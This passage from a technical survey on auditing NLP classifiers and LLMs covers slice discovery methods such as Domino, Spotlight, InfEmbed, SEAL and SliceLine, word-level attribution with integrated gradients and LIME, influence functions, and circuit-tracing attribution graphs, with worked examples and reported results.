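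Precision also depended on the choice of embedding. On natural images, it was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the trained classifier's own final-layer activations than with CLIP's embeddings. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on an irrelevant attribute has to represent it. Ebert and colleagues' experiment with planted terms is consistent with this explanation, since BERT's CLS encoding isolated the planted shortcut almost perfectly.

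d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, took a different route. Instead of dividing up the whole dataset, their method searches the model's final layer for one region where the average loss is high. Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it is largest when the model is confident and wrong. Every example gets a weight $k_i$ that depends on its distance from a centre $\mu$:

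$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

In this formula $x_i$ is the example's final-layer vector. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 further out, and $\tau$ sets how quickly it falls. The algorithm then adjusts $\mu$ and $\tau$ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible:

$$\max_{\mu,\tau} \; \frac{\sum_i k_i\, \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

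where $\ell_i$ is now the loss on example $i$, so higher is worse. Without the minimum total weight $S$, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst example. For text, d'Eon's team set $S$ to 5% of the dataset. To find a second region, the method lowers the losses of the examples it has already covered and runs again.

They tried it on 20,000 Amazon reviews and a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Reading the reviews in each spotlight revealed little, so they listed the words that were unusually frequent there. One spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English, consistently classified as negative. Another contained long reviews of novels, and a third contained reviews that mention returns and customer service.

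Sorting the reviews by loss would not have revealed these groups, because the reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint that a CD was a waste of money, labelled as four or five stars. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the spotlights picked out two difficult topics, packet switching and civil disobedience, but little other structure.

Eyuboglu's team compared Domino's mixture model with Spotlight on the same CLIP embeddings. On rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, the mixture model reached a mean precision of 0.64, more than twice that of any other method tested, including Spotlight. One likely reason is that Spotlight uses only the size of the loss, so a single region can mix false positives with false negatives.

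### Errors with the same cause in the training data

A model's errors can share a recognisable concept but have different causes. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo et al., 2023) therefore requires the errors in a slice to have the same cause, and looks for that cause in the training data. Its method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how retraining the model without a given training example would change the loss on a test example. InfEmbed treats two errors as having the same cause if the same training examples influence them in the same way.

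With 100,000 training examples, each test example would have 100,000 influence scores, which is too many to cluster easily. InfEmbed compresses them into an embedding of about 100 numbers. The dot product of two embeddings (the sum of the products of their matching entries) approximates the influence of one example on the other. K-means then groups the test examples by their embeddings.

Wang's team show what makes two examples similar in the simple case where only the model's last layer counts. The similarity is

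$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p') \; \cdot \; x^{\top}x'$$

where $x$ is the last-layer vector of one example, $p$ is the list of probabilities the model gave each class, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The primes mark the second example. The right-hand factor is large if the model represents the two examples alike. The left-hand factor is large if the model got them wrong in the same direction.

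If a model that chooses only between "business" and "world" labels two business articles "world" with 90% confidence each, $y-p$ is (0.9, −0.9) for both, and the left-hand factor for the pair is 1.62. The factor is 0.09 when one of them is compared with a business article that the model got right with 95% confidence, and −1.62 when it is compared with a world article wrongly labeled "business" with 90% confidence. Domino needs the tuning parameter $\gamma$ to keep different errors apart, whereas here the separation follows from the definition.

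On Eyuboglu's benchmark, InfEmbed was more precise than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and slice type. The largest gain was for rare slices in natural images, where InfEmbed's precision was 0.65 and Domino's was 0.40. Domino was more precise only for slices with noisy labels in the brain recordings, with 0.90 against 0.81.

The test on text used AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). A BERT classifier got 93% of 7,600 test articles right and made 475 errors. InfEmbed sorted all the articles into 25 groups. The classifier got only 3% of the 452 articles in nine of these groups right, so those nine contained over 90% of its errors.

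An accuracy of 0% is weak evidence that a group is useful, because InfEmbed's embeddings already depend on the true label and the prediction, so errors separate from correct answers almost by construction. Listing every business article that the model classified as "world" would also give 0% accuracy. InfEmbed's value depends on whether the examples in a group share something more specific than their true label and wrong prediction.

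One group consisted of 45 business articles that the model had classified as "world", about a British grocer, Nigeria's claim against Shell and cocoa farmers in Ivory Coast. Wang's team suggest that the model may treat any country name as a sign of world news, but they did not test this by editing the articles. In another group of 139 articles, most labels were "sci/tech" and most predictions were "business". These articles covered subjects like Intel's profits and a new Google search product, so the labels may be wrong, or at least no better than the model's predictions.

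InfEmbed can also list a slice's "opponents", the training examples that most increased the model's loss on that slice. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, one slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. Its opponents all contained clock hands, which look like thin snakes. In an experiment on X-rays, Wang's team planted a misleading mark in every training image of one class. About 80% of the worst slice's opponents had the mark. An auditor can therefore start by inspecting a slice's opponents, but still has to work out which of their features caused the errors.

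### Clustering errors in text

Few studies have carefully measured slice discovery on text. The broadest, *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023), introduces a benchmark built from nine classification datasets, with tasks that include judging grammar, inference, sentiment and toxicity. Its method, Edisa, is a mixture model like Domino's. The main difference is that Edisa uses the predicted probabilities and the difference $y-p$, which also appears in InfEmbed's formula, to account for how wrong the model was. Domino treats the label and the prediction as categories, so a narrow miss counts the same as a confident mistake.

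After fitting Edisa on labelled validation data, an auditor can apply it to texts without labels. If a new text falls into a group where the model did badly before, Edisa flags it as a likely error. Hua's team measured how many of the flagged texts the model had got wrong. They compared this with the results for texts chosen by Domino, texts on which the model was least confident, and texts chosen at random. The table gives averages over the nine datasets for three classifiers. ELECTRA, like RoBERTa, is a close relative of BERT.

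| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 18.1% |

On text, Domino did no better than picking the texts the model was least confident about. Edisa did better on average, but its lead varied. For BERT on comments about religion, 87% of the 135 texts Edisa flagged were real errors, compared with 49% for low confidence. On MultiNLI the figures were 61.1% and 60.9%, so the clustering added almost nothing.

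Auditors also want errors grouped by a common feature, and Edisa was much weaker at this than at finding errors. Hua's team mixed errors that shared one feature, such as a negation or an unusually deep sentence structure, with randomly chosen texts. Edisa's error slices contained 59% of the errors with the feature, but only 19% of the texts in those slices were errors with that feature. Domino's figures were 54% and 19%.

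To explain a slice, the benchmark checks which of 38 linguistic features are more common inside it than outside. The features include sentence length, passive voice and the religion of people mentioned. A feature counts if a significance test gives a p-value below 0.05. With 38 features per slice, one or two would pass by chance, so an auditor should treat the list as suggestions.

SEAL, a tool by Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022), keeps only the texts with the highest loss, roughly the worst 2%, and clusters their final-layer vectors with k-means. GPT-3 then generates a short name for each cluster from its texts. Clusters of more than 25 texts got useless names, such as "customer reviews of products", so SEAL splits large clusters further.

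Rajani's team then looked up all the texts in the evaluation data that matched a name, including those the model had handled well, and measured accuracy on the whole group. This is an important step, because a cluster of high-loss texts will have low accuracy whatever its members have in common. Some results for three sentiment classifiers were:

| Group, as named by GPT-3 | Texts | Accuracy in group | Overall accuracy |
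|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: club reviews | 574 | 90% | 95% |
| Yelp: waterfront business reviews | 11 | 72% | 95% |
| Amazon: Eragon book reviews | 28 | 67% | 89% |
| Amazon: SD card reviews | 13 | 61% | 89% |
| IMDB: movies starring "Bill" | 644 | 79% | 86% |

The largest drops are in the smallest groups. The group of waterfront businesses has only three errors in eleven reviews. The groups also include the high-loss texts that led SEAL to them, which lowers their measured accuracy. A fair estimate would need new reviews of SD cards or waterfront restaurants. The drop for clubs is more believable because it is based on 574 reviews. Even for clubs, the group's name describes a topic and doesn't explain why the model has trouble with it.

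In Rajani and colleagues' worked example, a person using SEAL finds a more useful pattern. The user reads one high-loss Yelp review in which the visit turned out differently from what the customer had expected, then searches the clusters for similar reviews and finds that the model does badly when a customer expected the worst and had a good time. SEAL also turned up labelling errors. Groups with names like "terrible food" contained reviews labelled positive, and in many cases the model had correctly disagreed with the label.

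### Searching combinations of listed properties

All the methods so far form a group first and leave its description for later. Slice Finder, introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), starts with the description. It searches only slices defined by a combination of properties, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". It works on tables, where each column supplies a property.

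For each candidate slice $S$, Slice Finder compares the average loss $\psi(S)$ with the average loss on the rest of the data, $S'$. It expresses the difference as an effect size:

$$\phi = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{\psi(S) - \psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the losses in the two groups. An effect size of 1 means the groups' average losses differ by about one standard deviation, and 0.2 is small by a common rule of thumb. In an example from Chung's team, a model predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. Its average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, an effect size of 0.28 for the slice of men. The average loss for people with doctorates was 0.56 and the effect size was 0.33, but there were only about 400 of them, compared with 20,000 men.

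Slice Finder starts with slices defined by a single property. If a slice has a large enough effect and passes a significance test, Slice Finder reports it and doesn't divide it further. Otherwise, it adds another property and tests again. Testing many slices makes false alarms more likely. With just eight independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is 34%. Slice Finder therefore keeps a budget for false alarms, which each test reduces and each discovery increases.

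Chung's team also tried k-means as a baseline, but it did badly, with average effect sizes around zero. That version grouped people by similarity alone and ignored the model's loss, so the result isn't evidence against methods such as Domino that use the model's errors to form groups.

SliceLine, by Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, searches the same kind of slice but guarantees to find the ones with the highest scores. The score rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

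$$sc = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar{e}_S}{\bar{e}} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

Here $\bar{e}_S$ is the average error in the slice, $\bar{e}$ is the average over all $n$ examples, $|S|$ is the size of the slice, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the auditor chooses. With $\alpha = 0.95$, a slice that holds a tenth of the data and has three times the average error scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.45. An auditor needs a value above 0.5, the default in the paper's pseudocode, because at that setting a slice could score above zero only if it contained more total error than the whole dataset.

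The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties, so an exact search is feasible only if it can skip most of them. SliceLine uses the fact that adding a property to a slice never increases its size or total error. If "female" and "PhD" together fall below the minimum size, so does every combination that includes both. The same fact puts an upper limit on the score of any narrower slice, and SliceLine skips those slices once the limit falls below the scores of the best slices found so far.

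Sagadeeva and Boehm note that Slice Finder can miss the worst slice because it stops at a broad slice with a moderate problem before reaching a narrower one with a severe problem. Their method, SliceLine, avoids this but drops the significance tests. They argue that a minimum slice size and a human check make false discoveries unlikely, though later tests on chance findings give reason to doubt this.

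A text has no columns, so an auditor has to compute properties such as length, language, topic or the presence of a negation before using either tool. The 38 features in Hua's benchmark could be used for this. The output is much easier to read than a cluster, but it can only describe errors using the properties on the list. Spotlight, by contrast, found the Spanish reviews even though no one had thought of language as a property.

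An LLM can help write the list, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline. *GH-ESD* (2025) applies the same idea to models that locate objects in images. It uses an LLM and descriptions of image regions to generate candidate failure patterns, then uses statistical tests to check which ones hold.

### Grouping by features inside the model

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) objects that phrases from CLIP or GPT-3 reflect how those models represent the examples in a slice, which may have little to do with why the audited model failed. It works with image classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then compute the label from those concepts alone. A wrong label can then usually be traced to a wrongly predicted concept, and CB-SLICE groups errors by these concepts. It outperformed earlier methods at recovering known biases, but few language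 models have a layer that predicts named concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. It learns these features without labels. Ideally, each feature represents a single concept, which a person can identify by reading the texts that activate the feature.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses these features to look for errors. Its tool, SAEfarer, analyses a BERT classifier trained on AG News. The classifier represents each token with 768 numbers, and the autoencoder re-expresses them with 6,144 features, eight of which are active for any one token. Some features are easy to interpret, such as one that responds to sports statistics, one to Nintendo consoles and one to hostages.

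SAEfarer ranks its 6,144 features because there are too many for an auditor to read. For each feature, it collects the articles in which at least one token activates that feature and computes a confusion matrix for those articles alone. The user then chooses a type of error to rank by. For example, the tool can sort the features by the share of their articles that are labelled "sci/tech" but that the model classified as "business". The groups overlap, unlike k-means clusters, because one article activates many features.

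The ranking counts a faint activation as much as a strong one, although faint activations are often less specific. For example, the feature for the Space Shuttle also activates weakly on the word "shuttled" in an unrelated article. Kerrigan and colleagues also stress that the ranking shows only correlation. A feature can be common in articles that the model gets wrong without contributing to the errors, and testing whether it contributes would require changing the feature or the text.

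Five Ph.D. students who work on interpretability tried the tool, each exploring the AG News model for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful and rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average, but some doubted the quality of the features, many of which had no clear meaning.

Students commonly asked to see whole articles, since SAEfarer showed only the most strongly activating token and a few words around it. When a feature had a high error rate, the snippets sometimes made the model's errors look reasonable, and the students could not tell whether the model or the label was wrong. This is a concern for AG News. Kerrigan's team show a feature associated with "sci/tech" articles that the model classified as "business". Wang's team, using a different BERT classifier, suspected wrong labels in the same kind of error.

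Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, involve a person earlier, while the slice is still forming. They start with one mistake, in which GPT-5 answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. GPT-5 also gave the wrong answer when asked whether one goes north or south to get from Ulaanbaatar to Paris. In active slice discovery, an algorithm proposes related candidates like this one, and an annotator decides whether each belongs to the same slice. A small classifier trained on the annotator's answers then picks the next candidate, usually the one it classifies with the least confidence.

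Zhang's team compared Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary internal vectors with sparse autoencoder features, using comments from the toxicity dataset Jigsaw. For a slice called "disagree", based on readers' reactions to a comment, the best result came from a small neural network on the ordinary vectors. With 250 of the 12,504 available labels, it correctly judged whether a comment belonged to the slice 85.8% of the time. The autoencoder features mainly helped a simpler classifier, which reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels on those features, compared with 81.0% with 3,500 labels on the ordinary vectors.

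Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, were easier to learn than slices about reactions, probably because identity slices have their own vocabulary. The accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how common each slice is. If a fifth of the comments belonged to "disagree", a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80%. People had defined the slices in advance, so the experiments measure how little effort it takes to recover a known group, not whether the method would discover a new failure pattern in Llama.

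## What can an auditor learn by starting from one example?

One comment in the Wikipedia Toxicity test set reads "fine with me", followed by the letters "ck". Its label is non-toxic, but the BERT classifier that Ebert and colleagues trained classified it as toxic. An auditor working bottom-up asks why the model made this error and whether it makes others for the same reason, whereas a slice discovery method would treat it as one error among many.

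The salience map gives "ck" the highest weight, which is a first clue. But the map doesn't show how much of the toxicity score "ck" accounts for, what the model would do without it, or where the model learned the association. Other kinds of instance-level explanation address those questions.

### How much each word contributed

The gradient for an input can be zero even when that input determined the output. Suppose a function rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so a plain gradient assigns $x$ no importance. A toxicity classifier's output can flatten in the same way when its score is near 0 or 1.

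Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method compares the input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, which for text can be a set of embeddings filled with zeros:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the straight line between them, and the factor in front is the distance from baseline to input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so $x$ gets a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

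The credits always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Suppose the classifier gave the "ck" comment a toxicity of 0.90 and the baseline 0.05. The tokens' credits would then sum to 0.85, and a credit of 0.80 for "ck" would mean it accounts for nearly all of the difference. Credits can also be negative, so a reassuring word such as "fine" could get −0.05. The gradient weights that Ebert's team used are unsigned and don't sum to the difference in scores.

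An auditor needs between 20 and 300 calls to the model to approximate the integral, which is little computation for one comment. Choosing the baseline is harder, since every credit is relative to it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score for the baseline is close to zero. But a row of zero embeddings does not correspond to any text, and neither do most of the points between it and the real comment, so the average includes the model's behaviour on inputs it never receives in use.

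How to split credit between words that matter only in combination is also partly a convention. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. A method based on Shapley values, from game theory, gives each input half. Two salience methods can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

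### What the model does without a word

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes words and watches the output. It works in four steps:

1. Make many variants of the text by deleting randomly chosen words.
2. Run the model on each variant and record its output.
3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original text.
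4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which words are present, using no more than a fixed number of words. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The linear model $g$ is the one that makes this weighted error smallest:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the formula, $f(z)$ is the audited model's output for variant $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which of the original words remain in $z$. $D$ is the distance between $z$ and the original text $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

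"Fine with me ck" has four words, so it has only 16 variants, including the empty one. If the eight variants with "ck" scored about 0.9 and the eight without it about 0.1, "ck" would get a coefficient of about 0.8 and the other words about zero. For a comment of 100 words, even 5,000 variants cover a negligible fraction of the possibilities, and a second run may pick different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this general kind of uncertainty when fitting LIME explanations.

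LIME's linear model can also fit poorly. If the NLP model reacts to two words only when they appear together, adding a separate coefficient for each word can't reproduce that exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the NLP model's outputs on the variants and showing that figure with the explanation.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, shows how one explanation can lead to a pattern. A classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts got 94% right on held-out data. The LIME explanation for one post consisted largely of words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A count over the training set then showed that "Posting" occurs in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the shortcut could affect a large share of posts. Held-out accuracy had not exposed it because the held-out posts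 had the same kind of headers.

### Where the model learned the association

Neither method explains why the model treats "ck" as a bad sign. Training-data attribution looks for the reason in the training set. The direct test would be to remove one training comment, retrain the model, check the prediction, and then repeat this for every other comment. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the result without retraining. The influence of a training example $z$ on the loss for a test example is

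$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\, g_{\text{test}}^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, g_z$$

where $g_z$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ are the gradients of the loss on the two examples, which show how steeply each loss changes with each of the trained model's weights. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $g_z$ captures how the training example pulls on the weights. The pull tends to be strong for examples that the model still gets wrong.
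- $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into an estimated change in the weights, which is small where the other training examples resist and large where they don't.
- $g_{\text{test}}$ converts the change in the weights into a change in the loss on the test example.

A negative value means that giving $z$ more weight would lower the test loss. To explain a mistake, an auditor can compute that loss using the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. For the "ck" comment, the training examples with the most negative values would then be those that contributed most to the "toxic" prediction.

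The Hessian makes this hard to compute. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a BERT classifier with 109 million weights it has about 12 quadrillion entries. With $n$ training examples and $p$ weights, building and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the test example's gradient. They do this once per test example, then multiply the result by each training example's gradient.

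This still requires computing one gradient per training example. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) report a run time of about ten minutes on one graphics card for a single test input and 10,000 training examples. They froze two thirds of BERT's layers to save time. If the time grew in proportion, the 393,000 examples in MultiNLI would take over six hours per test input.

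Koh and Liang also show that one error can lead an auditor to a problem in the training data. They trained a logistic regression model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving those three and one other child. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. They picked one of these children at random and ranked the training patients by their influence on that prediction. The four remaining children ranked highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

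Reading the model's coefficients would not have revealed this, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. An auditor who started from a single wrong prediction would have had a candidate failure pattern (children) and a likely cause (four unrepresentative records). This case was easy, though, because the researchers had planted an extreme imbalance, and because logistic regression meets the formula's assumption that the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it.

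Neural networks don't meet that assumption, but on a small image network with 2,616 weights, the predicted and actual effects of removing single training images had a correlation of 0.86. Han and colleagues ran a coarser check on BERT by removing the tenth of the training data that most supported a prediction and retraining the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for NLI. Removing a random tenth lowered confidence by 1.7% for sentiment and raised it by 0.1% for NLI. These results support the ranking as a whole, but they are weaker evidence for the few top examples that an auditor would read, because each removal took out 1,000 examples together.

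### Word overlap, which no single word can show

Han and colleagues mainly asked whether influential training examples and highlighted words support the same explanation of a prediction. They compared the two on 50 movie-review sentences and 30 NLI examples. From each, they deleted one word, chosen by its salience, and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples remained in the top ten. Their salience method gives positive weights to words that support the prediction and negative weights to words that oppose it.

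| Word deleted | Sentiment: examples still on the list | NLI: examples still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middling salience | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Strongest evidence against it | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The methods agree on sentiment, where deleting the most supportive word changed the list most. On NLI, deleting the word marked as counting against the prediction changed the list more than deleting the most supportive word did. Highlighted words mattered more than middling ones on both tasks, so the NLI highlights were not noise, but they didn't show whether a word supported or opposed the prediction.

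One of the NLI examples suggests why. The premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly answered that the premise entails the hypothesis. The training examples that most supported this answer included a pair in which both sentences were "Because you're having fun" and another that paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". In both pairs, as in the test example, the premise and hypothesis use many of the same words, but neither pair has anything to do with managers or the passive voice.

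The model may therefore have got this example right by matching words, a shortcut that fails on sentences such as "The secretary was encouraged by the manager". This would be hard to see in a salience map, because the map gives each word its own weight, and word overlap is a relation between two sentences.

Han and colleagues measured this effect for each test example. They plotted the influence of every training example against the word overlap between that training example's premise and hypothesis, then fitted a U-shaped curve. A steep curve means that the most influential examples, both supporting and opposing, have high overlap. The average steepness was 0.0033 on HANS, a test set in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and 0.0007 on ordinary MultiNLI examples. The model seems to rely on word overlap less in ordinary text than in a test designed to provoke that reliance.

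They also added "not" to HANS hypotheses, turning "the lawyers saw the professor" into "the lawyers did not see the professor". The slope for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the slope for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003. Adding "not" therefore changed which training examples influenced the prediction, which would be unlikely if the model ignored negation.

Han and colleagues stress that finding a property in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. In their results, the curve was equally steep whether the model had answered "entailment", as the overlap shortcut would suggest, or "non-entailment". They take this to mean that the model registers the overlap in both cases. If so, the measure can't identify which predictions the shortcut decided, and an auditor would still have to edit the sentences to find out.

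### Nearest neighbours of surprising mistakes

Ebert and colleagues traced single mistakes to the training data with a method that takes less computation and needs no Hessian. They read a sample of 200 comments that their toxicity classifier had got wrong. Most of the mistakes were unsurprising. For example, the model had labelled "failure at life loser" toxic, and the dataset's non-toxic label looks odd. But in 28 cases (14%), including "fine with me . ck", they could not understand the prediction from the text alone.

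For each of the 28, they found the five nearest neighbours among the training comments whose label matched the model's prediction. They compared comments by their salience vectors, keeping only the five most salient tokens in each. This limit had made little difference to the clusters, but here it worked better than keeping every token, because the many low-weight words would otherwise affect which comments counted as similar.

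The neighbours of the "ck" comment are insults and obscenities whose writers broke up swear words with punctuation, often leaving "ck" as a separate token. A model trained on such comments could learn to treat "ck" alone as a sign of abuse, and would then misclassify a harmless remark that ends with it. The neighbours of another comment, "dogs pee more than they poo", use "pee" in insults and crude jokes, which suggests that the model reacts to the word regardless of context.

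The researchers repeated the search with the three vectors that they had used as baselines for clustering, and counted how often the neighbours gave them a plausible rationale for the mistake:

| Vector used to find neighbours | Rationales found for the 28 mistakes |
|---|---|
| Salience, vocabulary | 22 |
| PMI-weighted words | 20 |
| Average embedding | 9 |
| CLS encoding | 6 |

Ebert and colleagues caution that what counts as a surprising mistake or a good rationale is subjective, so the difference between 22 and 20 may not be significant. The gap between these two vectors and the others is much larger. The CLS encoding's poor result is the most striking, since it had isolated the planted shortcut almost perfectly. Both of the better vectors have one entry per word, so their neighbours tend to share a word that a reader can easily spot.

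PMI weights led to nearly as many rationales, even though they ignore which words the model was sensitive to in this comment, so finding a rationale is weak evidence about the model's reasons. For a comment wrongly classified as toxic, the search also returned only comments labelled toxic, so any harmless uses of "ck" in the training data could not appear. An auditor could look up the non-toxic neighbours as well, then delete "ck" from this comment and add it to other harmless ones.

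Ebert and colleagues did not compare their neighbour-based method with influence functions. One reason they give is that developers must work out for themselves what the training examples returned by influence functions have in common with the test example, whereas salience vectors show which tokens make two comments similar. However, a neighbour may be similar to the test example without having affected what the model learned.

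### Following one answer through an LLM

An auditor who wants to know how an LLM got from an input to an output can use an attribution graph, which traces one output on one prompt back through features inside the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. An LLM has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The researchers train a substitute for the MLPs, made of features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder.

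For the prompt in question, they hold the attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the substitute's result differs from the original's. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The direct effect of one feature $s$ on another feature $t$ is now a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. These effects are the arrows of the graph. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Since hundreds of nodes often remain, the researchers group features with related meanings by hand.

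In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have reached that answer in two steps, through Texas, or memorised that Dallas and Austin go together. The graph showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

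A graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested its findings on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This counterfactual edit, made inside the model instead of in the text, confirms that the answer depended on the intermediate step.

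The same method can trace a mistake. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Asked about a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name a paper with confidence. The graphs suggest that features for "can't answer" are active by default and that recognising a name suppresses them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress them even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for known names and answers strongly enough, the model declined to answer. One wrong attribution led to a possible failure pattern in questions about people whose names are familiar to the model but whose work it can't reliably identify.

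Such clear results are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as that model in only half of the test cases. The corrections make the outputs match but don't guarantee that the substitute reaches them in the same way as the model. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it.

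Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs. The company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. *ADAG*'s automatic clusters recovered the steps from Dallas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B. Each graph covers a single prompt, so an auditor needs graphs for many prompts to learn how widely the model uses the same route.

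### Following a long answer back to the prompt

An attribution graph of this kind explains one token. When an LLM works through a problem in ten sentences, an auditor may instead want to know which earlier sentences the final answer depends on. A common approach measures how strongly each part of the prompt directly affects the answer, so it misses facts that the model used early on and carried forward in its intermediate steps.

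Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include those steps. Their method, CAGE, scores the influence of the prompt and of all earlier generated sentences on each new sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they sum to 1. With these scores in a matrix $A$, the total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

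where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the answer depends 20% on the first sentence of the prompt and 80% on an intermediate step, which in turn depends equally on the first and second sentences. The first sentence's total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and the second's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Direct influence alone would give the second sentence nothing.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They took arithmetic word problems and inserted "Unrelated sentence" between the relevant sentences. Their score is the share of relevant sentences that get roughly an equal part of the credit. For Llama 3 8B, with credit based on deleting sentences, CAGE raised the score from 0.26 to 0.44. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the score relies on the assumption that the model used every sentence it should have, and an auditor can't assume that when the answer is wrong.

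In another test, which makes no such assumption, the researchers removed prompt sentences in order of their credit and measured how quickly the original answer became less likely. CAGE's order lowered the probability faster in all 80 comparisons reported for the main experiments, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems. This is evidence about which text the answer depends on. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction of how influence spreads through the generated text, not as a reading of the model's internal computation.

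### What a single case offers that a group does not

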